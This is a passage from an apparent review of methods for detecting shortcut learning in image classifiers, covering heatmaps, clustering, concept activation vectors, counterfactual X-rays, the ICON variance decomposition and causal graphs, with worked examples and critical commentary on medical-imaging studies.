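In the horse example, the researchers discovered the shortcut from the heatmap. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can rely on explanations to discover shortcuts this way. They trained classifiers to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

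To make sure that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the signal's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any of the three signals. An ideal heatmap for a spurious model would highlight the signal and nothing else. They then made three comparisons:

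- **Known signal:** the spurious model's heatmaps for images with the signal, against the ideal map. High similarity is good.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's heatmaps for the same images, against the ideal map. High similarity is bad, because this model doesn't rely on the signal.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious model's heatmaps for clean images, against the normal model's. High similarity is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual.

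The table shows the results for the hospital tag. Similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. All four methods use gradients. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the actual one, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

| Task | Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
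|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| | Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Knee X-rays | Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| | Unknown signal | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | False alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
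| | Unknown signal | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The false alarms are the most worrying result. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map more closely when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). These scores may be inflated, since the ideal map is blank except for the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it. But a user would need a gap between the two models' scores to tell them apart, and for SmoothGrad on knee X-rays that gap is 0.01.

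The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal a tag that the user doesn't know about. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps is only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. This difference would help little in practice, because an engineer has no normal model to compare with, and two normal models might differ as much. The test is also severe because it uses only clean images, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The team that found the horse shortcut, by contrast, had tagged pictures to examine.

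Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
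|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The warning didn't help people with heatmaps. Only those who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the model.

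*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some of these explanations may be effective. It too covers signals that are unknown in advance, and it proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation. A person who has only one model may miss a difference that a measure can detect between two models' explanations, so the user study is the harder result to rebut.

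### Clustering with only ten exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested clustering, which Adebayo's team didn't. Clustering gives the user an overview of the tagged and the clean images together. The tests used conditions that Delzer and Bender consider typical of medicine, with little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, a spurious feature appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric versions, the feature appeared in half of one class, and the other class had ten exceptions. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, ran SpRAy on the results and checked the groups against the true labels.

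The table counts only minority images. The numbers of correct ones follow from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | True minority images | Images SpRAy put in the minority | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Boldness of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
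| Breast tissue, symmetric (one class only) | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 239 | 237 | 162 |

SpRAy was almost perfect on Squares, an artificial dataset in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square. Delzer and Bender found no usable grouping for the other class of the symmetric tissue images, for the asymmetric faces, or for either version of a task where gender correlated with blond hair.

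The watermark result surprised the researchers, because SpRAy's original success was finding a mark in the corner. But the horse tag was either present or absent, while this watermark appeared on every face and varied only in boldness. There were also far fewer exceptions, and ten varied faces may not share a pattern that a clustering algorithm can detect.

These figures are probably close to the best a user could get, because Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for and tried many network layers and settings until the groups made sense. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would find the same groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they mostly had to draw the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. Clear heatmaps often led to useless groups on the face images, while poor-looking ones worked well on Squares. Success seemed to depend on whether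 the maps within a group were alike and different from those of other groups.

Some of the failures look more like discoveries. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the slide and occurred in only one class. In the blond-hair task, it grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as distractions because they had labels only for the planned features. An auditor who wasn't looking for particular features would have found these groupings useful, but would still have to test whether the network's accuracy depended on the bar or the background colour.

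Imperfect groups matter when a repair method uses them. For the follicles, one method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut raised average accuracy over the four groups from the unrepaired network's 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Another method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels (78.3%) than with the true ones (76.6%), so part of the variation is chance.

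### Statistics over a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues automate the detection step with a method called OSCAR. It tests the idea that a model with a shortcut linked to gender will rank image regions by importance in much the same order as a model trained to recognise gender. Besides the audited model, it uses the balanced reference model and the attribute model described earlier.

1. Compute a heatmap for every test image with each of the three models. The default method is Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer according to their effect on the prediction.
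2. Divide every image into the same regions, average the scores in each region and rank the regions from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives each model one rank profile for the whole dataset.
4. Correlate the profiles of the audited model and the attribute model, after removing what the reference model's profile can explain.

The last step is a partial correlation. If r_TA is the correlation between the audited and attribute models, and r_TB and r_AB are their correlations with the balanced model, it equals:

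(r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Suppose r_TA is 0.6. If the correlations with the balanced model are 0.8 and 0.75, the result is zero, because all three models rely on the middle of the face. If both correlations are 0.2, the result is 0.58, and the balanced model doesn't account for the similarity.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in face photographs, with gender as the attribute, and on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, both with sex as the attribute. They made the correlation between the label and the attribute extreme in the audited models' training data. Of 10,000 face photographs, for example, only 25 showed blond men and only 25 showed women who weren't blond. The table gives the partial correlations over all the ways of dividing the images.

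| Data | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans (3D version, 95 anatomical regions) | 0.89 | not tested |

A high value alone wouldn't prove much, so they also raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. As the shortcut became less useful, the partial correlation fell and worst-group accuracy rose. The plain correlation r_TA responded much less, as did a measure of encoding like the one in ShorT. For gender in the ResNet-50 face models, a simple classifier on the last internal layer had an AUROC of 0.982 with the most biased training data and 0.972 with balanced data.

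OSCAR also scores each region for its part in the correlation. In the face models, the high scores fell on the lower face. Achara and colleagues checked these maps by weakening the marked regions inside the network at test time and strengthening the regions linked to the task. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on faces rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the same map to random places, accuracy averaged 21.1%. InceptionV3 improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. This test supports the maps more strongly than the correlations do, because it shows that the marked regions affect the model's mistakes.

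The significance tests are less convincing. Achara and colleagues get p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats each region as a separate observation. But a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions for images of this size, and some of their divisions have 256 regions. Neighbouring regions then share nearly the same score, so there are far fewer independent observations than regions, and the p-values are probably too small. They also compute confidence intervals by resampling the images, but this measures a different uncertainty and doesn't correct the p-values.

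OSCAR needs images in which the same region shows roughly the same thing from one image to the next. Cropped faces and chest X-rays come close, and the brain scans had to be aligned with an atlas. Photographs of birds would not qualify, since the bird can be anywhere in the frame. Because the profile describes the whole test set, a shortcut that the model uses in only a small subset could fail to show up in the median.

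### Cues that are invisible or spread over the image

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in the input, but a person has to work out what the evidence is. This is easy when the heatmap highlights a copyright tag, but the location helps very little when it highlights a blurred background, because the model could have used the background's colour, its objects or its blur. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four heatmap methods struggled to indicate reliance on the blur, even when the tester knew about the blur.

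Clustering helps with some of these cues, because SpRAy can use relevance scores from a deeper layer, where features that overlap in the picture may be easier to separate. Delzer and Bender got their tissue results from the last layers of the network, and in one class they recovered nine of the ten exceptions to a colour cast that covers the entire slide. A map of such a layer can't be read by laying it over the photograph, so a person has to look at the images in a group and guess what they have in common. This is possible for a purple tint. Gender is harder because it combines hairstyle, beard, make-up and the shape of the chin, and in this case the clustering itself failed, before anyone had to interpret the groups.

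OSCAR can detect a cue that no person can see, provided that someone has recorded the attribute. Its rank profiles can agree even if doctors don't know how a network recognises a patient's sex in a brain scan. The profiles may also give some evidence of whether the cue is local. As exceptions became more common in the training data, the partial correlation turned negative for faces but mostly faded towards zero for chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a sign of features in particular places and the second as a sign of diffuse features, such as the shadow of breast tissue. They are cautious about this interpretation because fluid around the lungs has no fixed position either, which alone could blur the profiles.

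The maps were much less useful for the X-rays. Weakening the marked regions raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. If the trace of a patient's sex covers the same tissue as the signs of disease, weakening a region can't remove the trace without also removing signs of disease.

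## Explanation by concept, representation and counterfactual

A heatmap is of little use when a cue covers the whole image, as signs of a patient's sex do in a chest X-ray. Testers can instead examine the network's activations, the list of numbers each layer computes from an image. A property such as sex or the presence of a ruler may correspond to a pattern in those numbers. Researchers call the property a concept if people can name it. Testers can also generate counterfactual images, which show, for example, how an X-ray might look if the patient had a different diagnosis.

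### Fitting the direction of a concept

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a melanoma classifier recognises rulers, which often lie beside malignant lesions in its training images. The auditor collects images with and without rulers, runs the classifier on them and records the activations a(x) of one layer. A linear probe is a simple second classifier that tries to detect the ruler from those activations alone:

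ruler present if w · a(x) + b > 0

Training the probe sets the weights w and the offset b but leaves the melanoma classifier unchanged. If the probe also works on new images, the layer encodes rulers in a way that a weighted sum of its activations can detect. The weights define a direction in activation space, and images with rulers lie further along it than images without. Kim and colleagues introduced such directions in 2018 as concept activation vectors (CAVs).

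The direction that best separates images with rulers from those without can differ from the direction in which adding a ruler moves the activations. For example, a layer might have two neurons, the first responding to both rulers and brightness and the second only to brightness. The best probe subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's, so w = (1, −1). But adding a ruler changes only the first neuron's activation, so it moves the activations along (1, 0).

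Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, therefore choose the type of CAV by its purpose. They use a classifier's weights to find images that contain a concept, because subtracting distractions such as brightness reduces errors. To estimate the concept's own direction, they recommend a more robust type of CAV. One version subtracts the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if the two sets are equally bright.

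### Scoring the model's sensitivity

A direction h shows where the layer encodes the concept. To find out whether the concept affects the prediction, testers calculate how the output changes when the activations move a little way along h. If f is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the score for "melanoma", the sensitivity for image x is:

S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · h

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the score responds to each neuron. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then summarises the sensitivities over n images:

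TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / n

If moving towards the "ruler" concept raises the melanoma score in 85 of 100 images, TCAV is 0.85. A TCAV of 0.5 means that the concept raises the melanoma score as often as it lowers it, so Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5, which is 0.35 here.

The choice of direction can change the measured sensitivity. Suppose the melanoma score in the two-neuron example depends only on the brightness neuron, so the gradient is (0, 1). The probe's direction then gives a sensitivity of −1, which wrongly implies that rulers lower the score, while the ruler's own direction gives the correct value of 0.

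A TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect. A concept that raises the class score by a negligible amount in every image gets the maximum of 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of images and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.6. Concept scores did better than heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, but someone has to think of the concept and find labelled examples before computing a score.

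### Finding concepts without a list

A tester can avoid drawing up a list by inspecting single neurons, looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Pahde and colleagues describe two problems with this. Several neurons may encode the same concept, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address these problems by re-expressing a layer's activations through a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each unit will represent one concept.

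Other methods look for directions that combine many neurons. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most. Neuhaus and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers, kept the top 128 directions and ranked them by the classifier's confidence, so that people had fewer to inspect. But a direction with high variance may not match anything a person would recognise, and the artifact that matters may not have its own direction.

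Chormai and colleagues search for relevant subspaces, which are groups of directions that matter for a prediction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the aim as separating an explanation into components for different concepts. The heatmap for a waterbird might split into one for the webbed feet and another for the waves. A person could then reject the waves even if the two overlapped in the image.

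Müller and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, adds some random noise to them, and reconstructs the image from the result. Ideally, each number controls one feature. A person can change one number, reconstruct the image and see whether the background, the tint or the object has changed. A VAE trained only on the dataset describes the data, not the classifier, so a feature it links to the label is only a candidate shortcut, and someone still has to test whether the classifier uses it.

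Bykov and colleagues compare what a network treats as similar with what people consider similar. They derive a functional distance between two of the network's outputs from the inputs that activate them most strongly. For the distance in meaning, they use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the Wu-Palmer measure:

similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared category / (depth of the first word + depth of the second word)

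If two words are each ten levels down in WordNet and their closest shared category is at level 9, as it might be for two kinds of antelope, their similarity is 18/20, or 0.9. If that category is at level 2, as it might be for a dog and a sledge, the similarity is 0.2. A network that treats dogs and sledges as nearly the same class may be responding to the snow in both sets of images. This method needs classes with names in WordNet, and it would miss a shortcut that affects only one class.

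Shortcut detection methods also cover transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in image recognition. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya et al., ICCV 2025) presents a method that both detects and mitigates shortcuts without needing labels for them.

### Searching four medical datasets for artifacts

Pahde and colleagues compared several of these approaches on medical data. They chose artifacts that earlier researchers had found in the images and added one artifact of their own to a single class in each dataset.

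| Data and task | Artifacts already present | Added artifact |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019: melanoma in skin images | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| HyperKvasir: abnormalities in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert: enlarged heart in chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Increased brightness |
| PTB-XL: heart disease in electrocardiograms | None studied | Static noise in the first second of one lead |

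They trained two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on the images, and a one-dimensional network on the electrocardiograms. They then compared images to look for groups that the network classifies for an unusual reason, and compared neurons to look for groups that respond to something unusual. In both cases, they calculated the distance between every pair, drew the result as a two-dimensional map and inspected the outliers.

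To compare neurons, they used DORA, which generates an input that activates one neuron as strongly as possible and measures how the other neurons respond. Neurons with similar response patterns are close together on the map. They also compared neurons by their LRP relevance, so that two neurons are close if they matter for the same images. The table shows some of the outliers for a ResNet-50's melanoma class.

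| What the method compared | Outlier groups |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps of the images (SpRAy) | Black circle |
| Relevance of a late layer's neurons in each image (SpRAy) | Black circle, rulers |
| Neurons' responses to generated inputs (DORA) | Rulers, white hair |
| Neurons' relevance across images | Rulers, bluish tint |

The images with rulers were scattered across the map based on heatmaps, probably because a ruler can be anywhere in a picture. They formed a group when Pahde and colleagues compared the relevance of neurons instead, because the same neurons mattered wherever the ruler was.

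Looking for outliers works less well when a shortcut dominates, because if the network uses a timestamp for most images of a class, the images without it are the unusual ones. Pahde and colleagues found that strong artifacts, such as the timestamp and the static noise, might not stand out clearly in the comparison of neurons. For such cases they suggest prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which group a class's images by relevance and describe the typical member of each group, so common strategies are visible too. The brightness artifact was hard to see on the map of neurons, but PCX and SpRAy both revealed it.

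Pahde and colleagues could detect each artifact they considered with at least one method, but they knew which artifacts to look for. An auditor without this knowledge would have to judge every outlier group, and some are ambiguous. For example, a bluish tint could come from the camera or from the lesion itself. Pahde and colleagues warn that a model's unusual reasoning can also be clinically valid but rarely needed.

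Once someone has identified an artifact in a few images, a CAV can find more of them. The score for each image is its position along the artifact's direction:

s(x) = h · a(x)

A person inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels and refits the CAV. This revealed missing labels in the existing annotations, as images near the top of the ranking contained rulers or pacemakers that had not been labelled. CAVs generally ranked images better than the best single neuron. CAVs for pacemakers worked in later layers but failed in earlier ones.

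The same direction can produce a heatmap for one concept. Pahde and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by its entry in h and pass these products back to the pixels with LRP. For the black circle, the heatmaps overlapped poorly with the true area because the networks responded mostly to the circle's border. Using such a heatmap to paint over the artifact would leave most of it in the picture.

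Finding a group of ruler images or ruler neurons doesn't prove that rulers change the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues tested whether the artifacts they had added changed the networks' predictions by inserting them into test images of every class. The untreated networks became much less accurate, which confirms that they relied on the artifacts.

### Counterfactual X-rays for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such systems failed on data from new hospitals. The way researchers had collected the training data was close to ideal for learning shortcuts, because many datasets included a source in which all patients had the same COVID-19 status. A network could often get the answer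 by recognising where an image came from.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team used saliency maps (a type of heatmap), manual edits and generated images to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted text, arrows and the corners of images.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that the generated images came from generative adversarial networks. One network produces images while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. For counterfactuals, the generator learns to alter a real X-ray so that it looks like one from a patient with a different COVID-19 status. A person then compares the two versions. The difference may be medical if only the lungs have changed,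 but if the generator has also changed the letters in the corner, those letters differ between the two groups of training images.

Radiologists could use the saliency maps to judge whether a network was focusing on something irrelevant. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the cues included laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side), arrows, annotations found in only one dataset, and image borders. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, adds the patient's position. A saliency map could hardly show that cue, because changing a patient's position moves the whole body within the image, but a pair of generated images can show it directly.

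The evidence a counterfactual provides depends on how its generator was trained. If the generator learned only from the two groups of X-rays, its changes show how the data differ, which is evidence of a spurious correlation. They show a shortcut only if they change the audited network's prediction. One generated image may also change the letters, the patient's position and the lungs together, so a different prediction doesn't reveal which change mattered. Manual edits can help because a tester can move a single marker and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

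Weng, Pegios and colleagues make the generated change more specific. They use a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to add or remove one suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker. A mask limits the change to part of the image. The resulting change in the classifier's output measures the shortcut's effect, much as in a perturbation test. However, the tester must already suspect a particular shortcut to use this method.

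A counterfactual can also be a change inside the network rather than an image. Sikka and colleagues, whose work Steinmann and colleagues place in the same subcategory, excite particular neurons and check whether accuracy drops. They are looking for "ghost neurons", which behave differently when the input contains a trigger that an attacker planted during training.

DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that testing a network on external data isn't enough to show that it relies on medically relevant signs. If two hospitals both photograph their sickest patients lying down, a network that relies on position could do well at both. A generated image could still show that position differs between the groups.

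### A layer can encode a concept that the model doesn't use

The main difficulty for probes is that a network can encode a concept without using it to make predictions. For example, an early layer that detects edges must respond to a ruler's edges even if later layers ignore them. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this problem. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can accurately detect concepts that are irrelevant to the network's task. Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties from a network's internal representation often left its predictions unchanged. The chest X-ray tests with ShorT supported the same conclusion, since networks that encoded age about equally well differed greatly in fairness.

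Correlations among concepts cause a related error. Suppose a brain-scan classifier relies on sex, and men in the data have higher incomes on average. A probe can then predict income from the activations better than chance because the activations encode sex. Its accuracy reflects the correlation between sex and income in the dataset more than it reflects the network.

TCAV should avoid some of these errors, because it measures the effect on the output. But if two concepts usually occur together, their CAVs can point in nearly the same direction. Erogullari and colleagues found this for beards and neckties in CelebA, where both occur almost only in pictures of men. Moving a generative model's activations towards "necktie" also added facial hair. TCAV scores can also vary greatly with the choice of example images, and are often inconsistent between neighbouring layers of the same network.

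Good test accuracy doesn't prove that a network has discarded a concept either. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared training methods that try to separate signs of disease from other information, such as a patient's sex. When they analysed the networks' internal representations, they found differences between the methods that didn't show up in classification metrics. A network that still encodes sex may do well on one test set but start using sex again after further training, so an auditor may want to know about the encoding even if the network doesn't currently use it.

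### Sharing out a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues argue that testing one concept at a time is the wrong approach. Their method, ICON (Independent Canonical concepts), asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the other concepts and the label have been taken into account. It needs images or scans with annotations for every concept:

1. Put all the concepts, the label and the neurons' activations on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
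2. Find a weighted sum of concepts (including the label) and a weighted sum of neurons that have the highest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Remove what that pair of sums accounts for and repeat, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and neurons.
4. For each pair, explain the sum of neurons with one concept after another, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones have not explained.
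5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

The credits and the unexplained share add up to 1:

Σ_k Imp(c_k) + unexplained share = 1

In a hypothetical layer with a single neuron, the neuron correlates with sex at 0.8, and sex correlates with income at 0.5. The neuron responds to income only through sex, so its correlation with income is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Tested separately, sex explains 64% of the neuron's variance (0.8²) and income explains 16% (0.4²). ICON starts with sex and assigns it 64%. Income explains no additional variance, so ICON assigns it 0%, leaving 36% unexplained.

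This rule can also underestimate a real shortcut. Suppose the neuron responds to both concepts, with a weight of 0.6 for sex and 0.5 for income, plus a little noise. Its correlations with them are 0.85 and 0.80, and together they explain 91% of its variance. ICON attributes 72% to sex and only 19% to income, although the weights are almost equal. The data can't determine which concept should get the variance that either could explain. Rane and colleagues assign it to the stronger concept to reduce false alarms, but an auditor may then miss a second shortcut.

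### Testing ICON on simulated images

To measure errors against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated small pictures of coloured shapes from a causal model with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. Two of these also affected the label, so they were confounders in the causal sense. The 85 concepts that did not affect the images should have received no importance, but many of them correlated with concepts that did. The team trained 90 networks and determined each concept's true importance by varying it in the causal model and measuring the resulting variance in each layer.

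They compared ICON with seven baselines: linear probes, two types of CAV and four standard statistical measures. For each method, they scaled the scores to add up to 1 and calculated the error as:

error = ½ Σ_k |true importance of k − estimated importance of k|

An error of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means complete disagreement. Each method received the same 30 concepts and 500 images.

| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
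|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Marginal R² is the variance a concept explains on its own. Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when a regression omits the concept but keeps all the others.

At the output score, ICON did worse than the best baseline by 0.01. This small difference matters for choosing a method because the output layer determines the prediction. An auditor who only wants to know which concepts the final score follows could use an ordinary regression, without access to the inner layers. Regression worked well here because the output is a single number. ICON has a clearer advantage with small samples and with long lists of concepts, which raised every baseline's error. In the layer before the output, ICON's performance levelled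 off at about 250 images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it.

ICON's lead came mostly from ignoring irrelevant concepts. When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's increased by a factor of at most 1.2.

The simulation favors ICON partly because it defines true importance as a share of variance, which ICON estimates directly, while probes and CAVs measure other quantities. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale accounts for part of those methods' errors. The concepts that affected the images were also independent of one another, so the simulation had no case like the neuron that uses both sex and income, where giving the shared variance to the stronger concept would distort the importance estimates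 most.

### An artifact that the model had never seen

Rane and colleagues next trained ten networks to classify skin images. They removed all images with a natural black microscope circle and added the circle to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in the training data. The networks relied more on the circle as this share rose. For the network with the strongest shortcut, balanced accuracy was 7.0 percentage points higher on test images with the usual circles than on clean ones. ICON's score for the circle at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the variance that the concepts and labels explained.

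In the more revealing test, the team audited the clean network, which had been trained on images without the circle. The correlation between the circle and melanoma in the test images ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. Over the last two layers, the linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the circle, and its score rose with the correlation. Both CAV methods also gave high scores, which changed erratically. ICON's score stayed below 1%. Because the network stayed the same, the changes in the other methods' scores came from the auditing images.

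Rane and colleagues treat the shortcut's true importance to the clean network as zero because that network couldn't have learned it. This is reasonable, but a large black circle might still affect the predictions of a network that has never seen one, as an unusual edit can in a perturbation test. Comparing predictions on otherwise identical images with and without the circle would have shown whether it did.

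ICON's low score should also be compared with its score on a network that does use the circle. When the circle and melanoma correlate at 0.94, ICON assigns their shared variance to whichever explains more, which could be the label even if the network relies on the circle. Rane and colleagues tested how well ICON tracks the shortcut only on images where the correlation was 0.30. An auditor should therefore use data in which the suspected shortcut and the label often occur separately. If they always occurred together, their two columns of data would be identical and no regression could separate their effects.

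### Checking the result on brain scans

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, in which no artifact had been planted. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who reported never binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% by chance. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, while the linear probe also gave high scores to several health-related concepts. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. About two thirds of the gain over chance had therefore depended on the correlation with sex.

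A second network estimated age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Here the probe ranked age first, then employment status, then sex. Employment status probably ranked high because retired people are older, so it carries much of the same information as age. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and no more than 0.4% to any other concept.

The team checked the highest-ranked concepts from both methods in two ways. First, they broke the correlation between each concept and age in the test data and measured the change in the network's error. For the six concepts they could test this way, the error changed by at most 0.07 years, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Second, they tested whether the output still depended on a concept after allowing for age and the other selected concepts. It did for the date of the scan, reaction time and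 frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three concepts after age. The concepts that only the probe had ranked highly failed both checks, except employment status, for which only one check was possible and which failed that one.

The 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variance in the age network's output unexplained. Rane and colleagues point out that this could come from a concept missing from the list or from one that the network encodes nonlinearly. ICON cannot distinguish between these causes or identify a missing concept. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, so even if every listed artifact scored low, the networks could still rely on an unlisted one.

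## Causal methods: using knowledge of how the data arose

Flip rates, heatmaps and concept scores show what a network uses, but someone still has to decide whether the network should use it. Lin and colleagues proved that the samples alone are not enough to decide this. Causal methods base the decision on assumptions about how the data arose, for example that a scanner affects an X-ray but doesn't cause the disease.

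### Graphs, confounders and interventions

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, give the standard formula that links such a graph to data:

P(V₁, …, V_d) = Π_i P(V_i | direct causes of V_i)

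Each factor is a mechanism, the rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes. A confounder of two variables is a cause of both.

In the bird example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a bird's characteristics C influence both the background B and the label Y, but B and Y don't directly influence each other. The joint distribution of the three variables is therefore P(C) · P(B | C) · P(Y | C).

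An intervention sets a variable by force. Researchers write do(B = water) for an experiment in which someone places every bird in front of water, whatever its species. The bird no longer influences its background, so the factor P(B | C) drops out and the others stay as they were:

P(Y | do(B = water)) = Σ_C P(C) · P(Y | C) = P(Y)

This can differ greatly from what a network is trained on. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 56 of the 3,554 with a land background. Waterbirds make up 1,113 of all 4,795 images.

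| Background | Share of waterbirds as observed | Share if someone sets the background |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 85.2% | 23.2% |
| Land | 1.6% | 23.2% |

The observed gap of 83.6 points disappears under intervention, so the background has no effect on the label. This conclusion depends on the graph as well as the counts. If the label stood for habitat, the arrow would run from background to label, and the same counts would give 85.2% and 1.6% under intervention too. The real Waterbirds pictures fit neither graph exactly, because their makers chose each background according to the label, so the arrow runs from label to background. Intervening on the background then gives 23.2% again.

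### An effect on the label or an effect on the model

Researchers use the word "causal" both for a feature's effect on the label in the world and for its effect on a model's output. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, measure the two separately. For an attribute A with two values, the effect on the label is:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

They measure the effect on the model as ΔProb, the change in the predicted probability when the attribute changes in the input. They count an attribute as a shortcut if its TE is zero but its ΔProb is above zero. Swapping the background, for example, changes every prediction of the background-only model but none of the labels.

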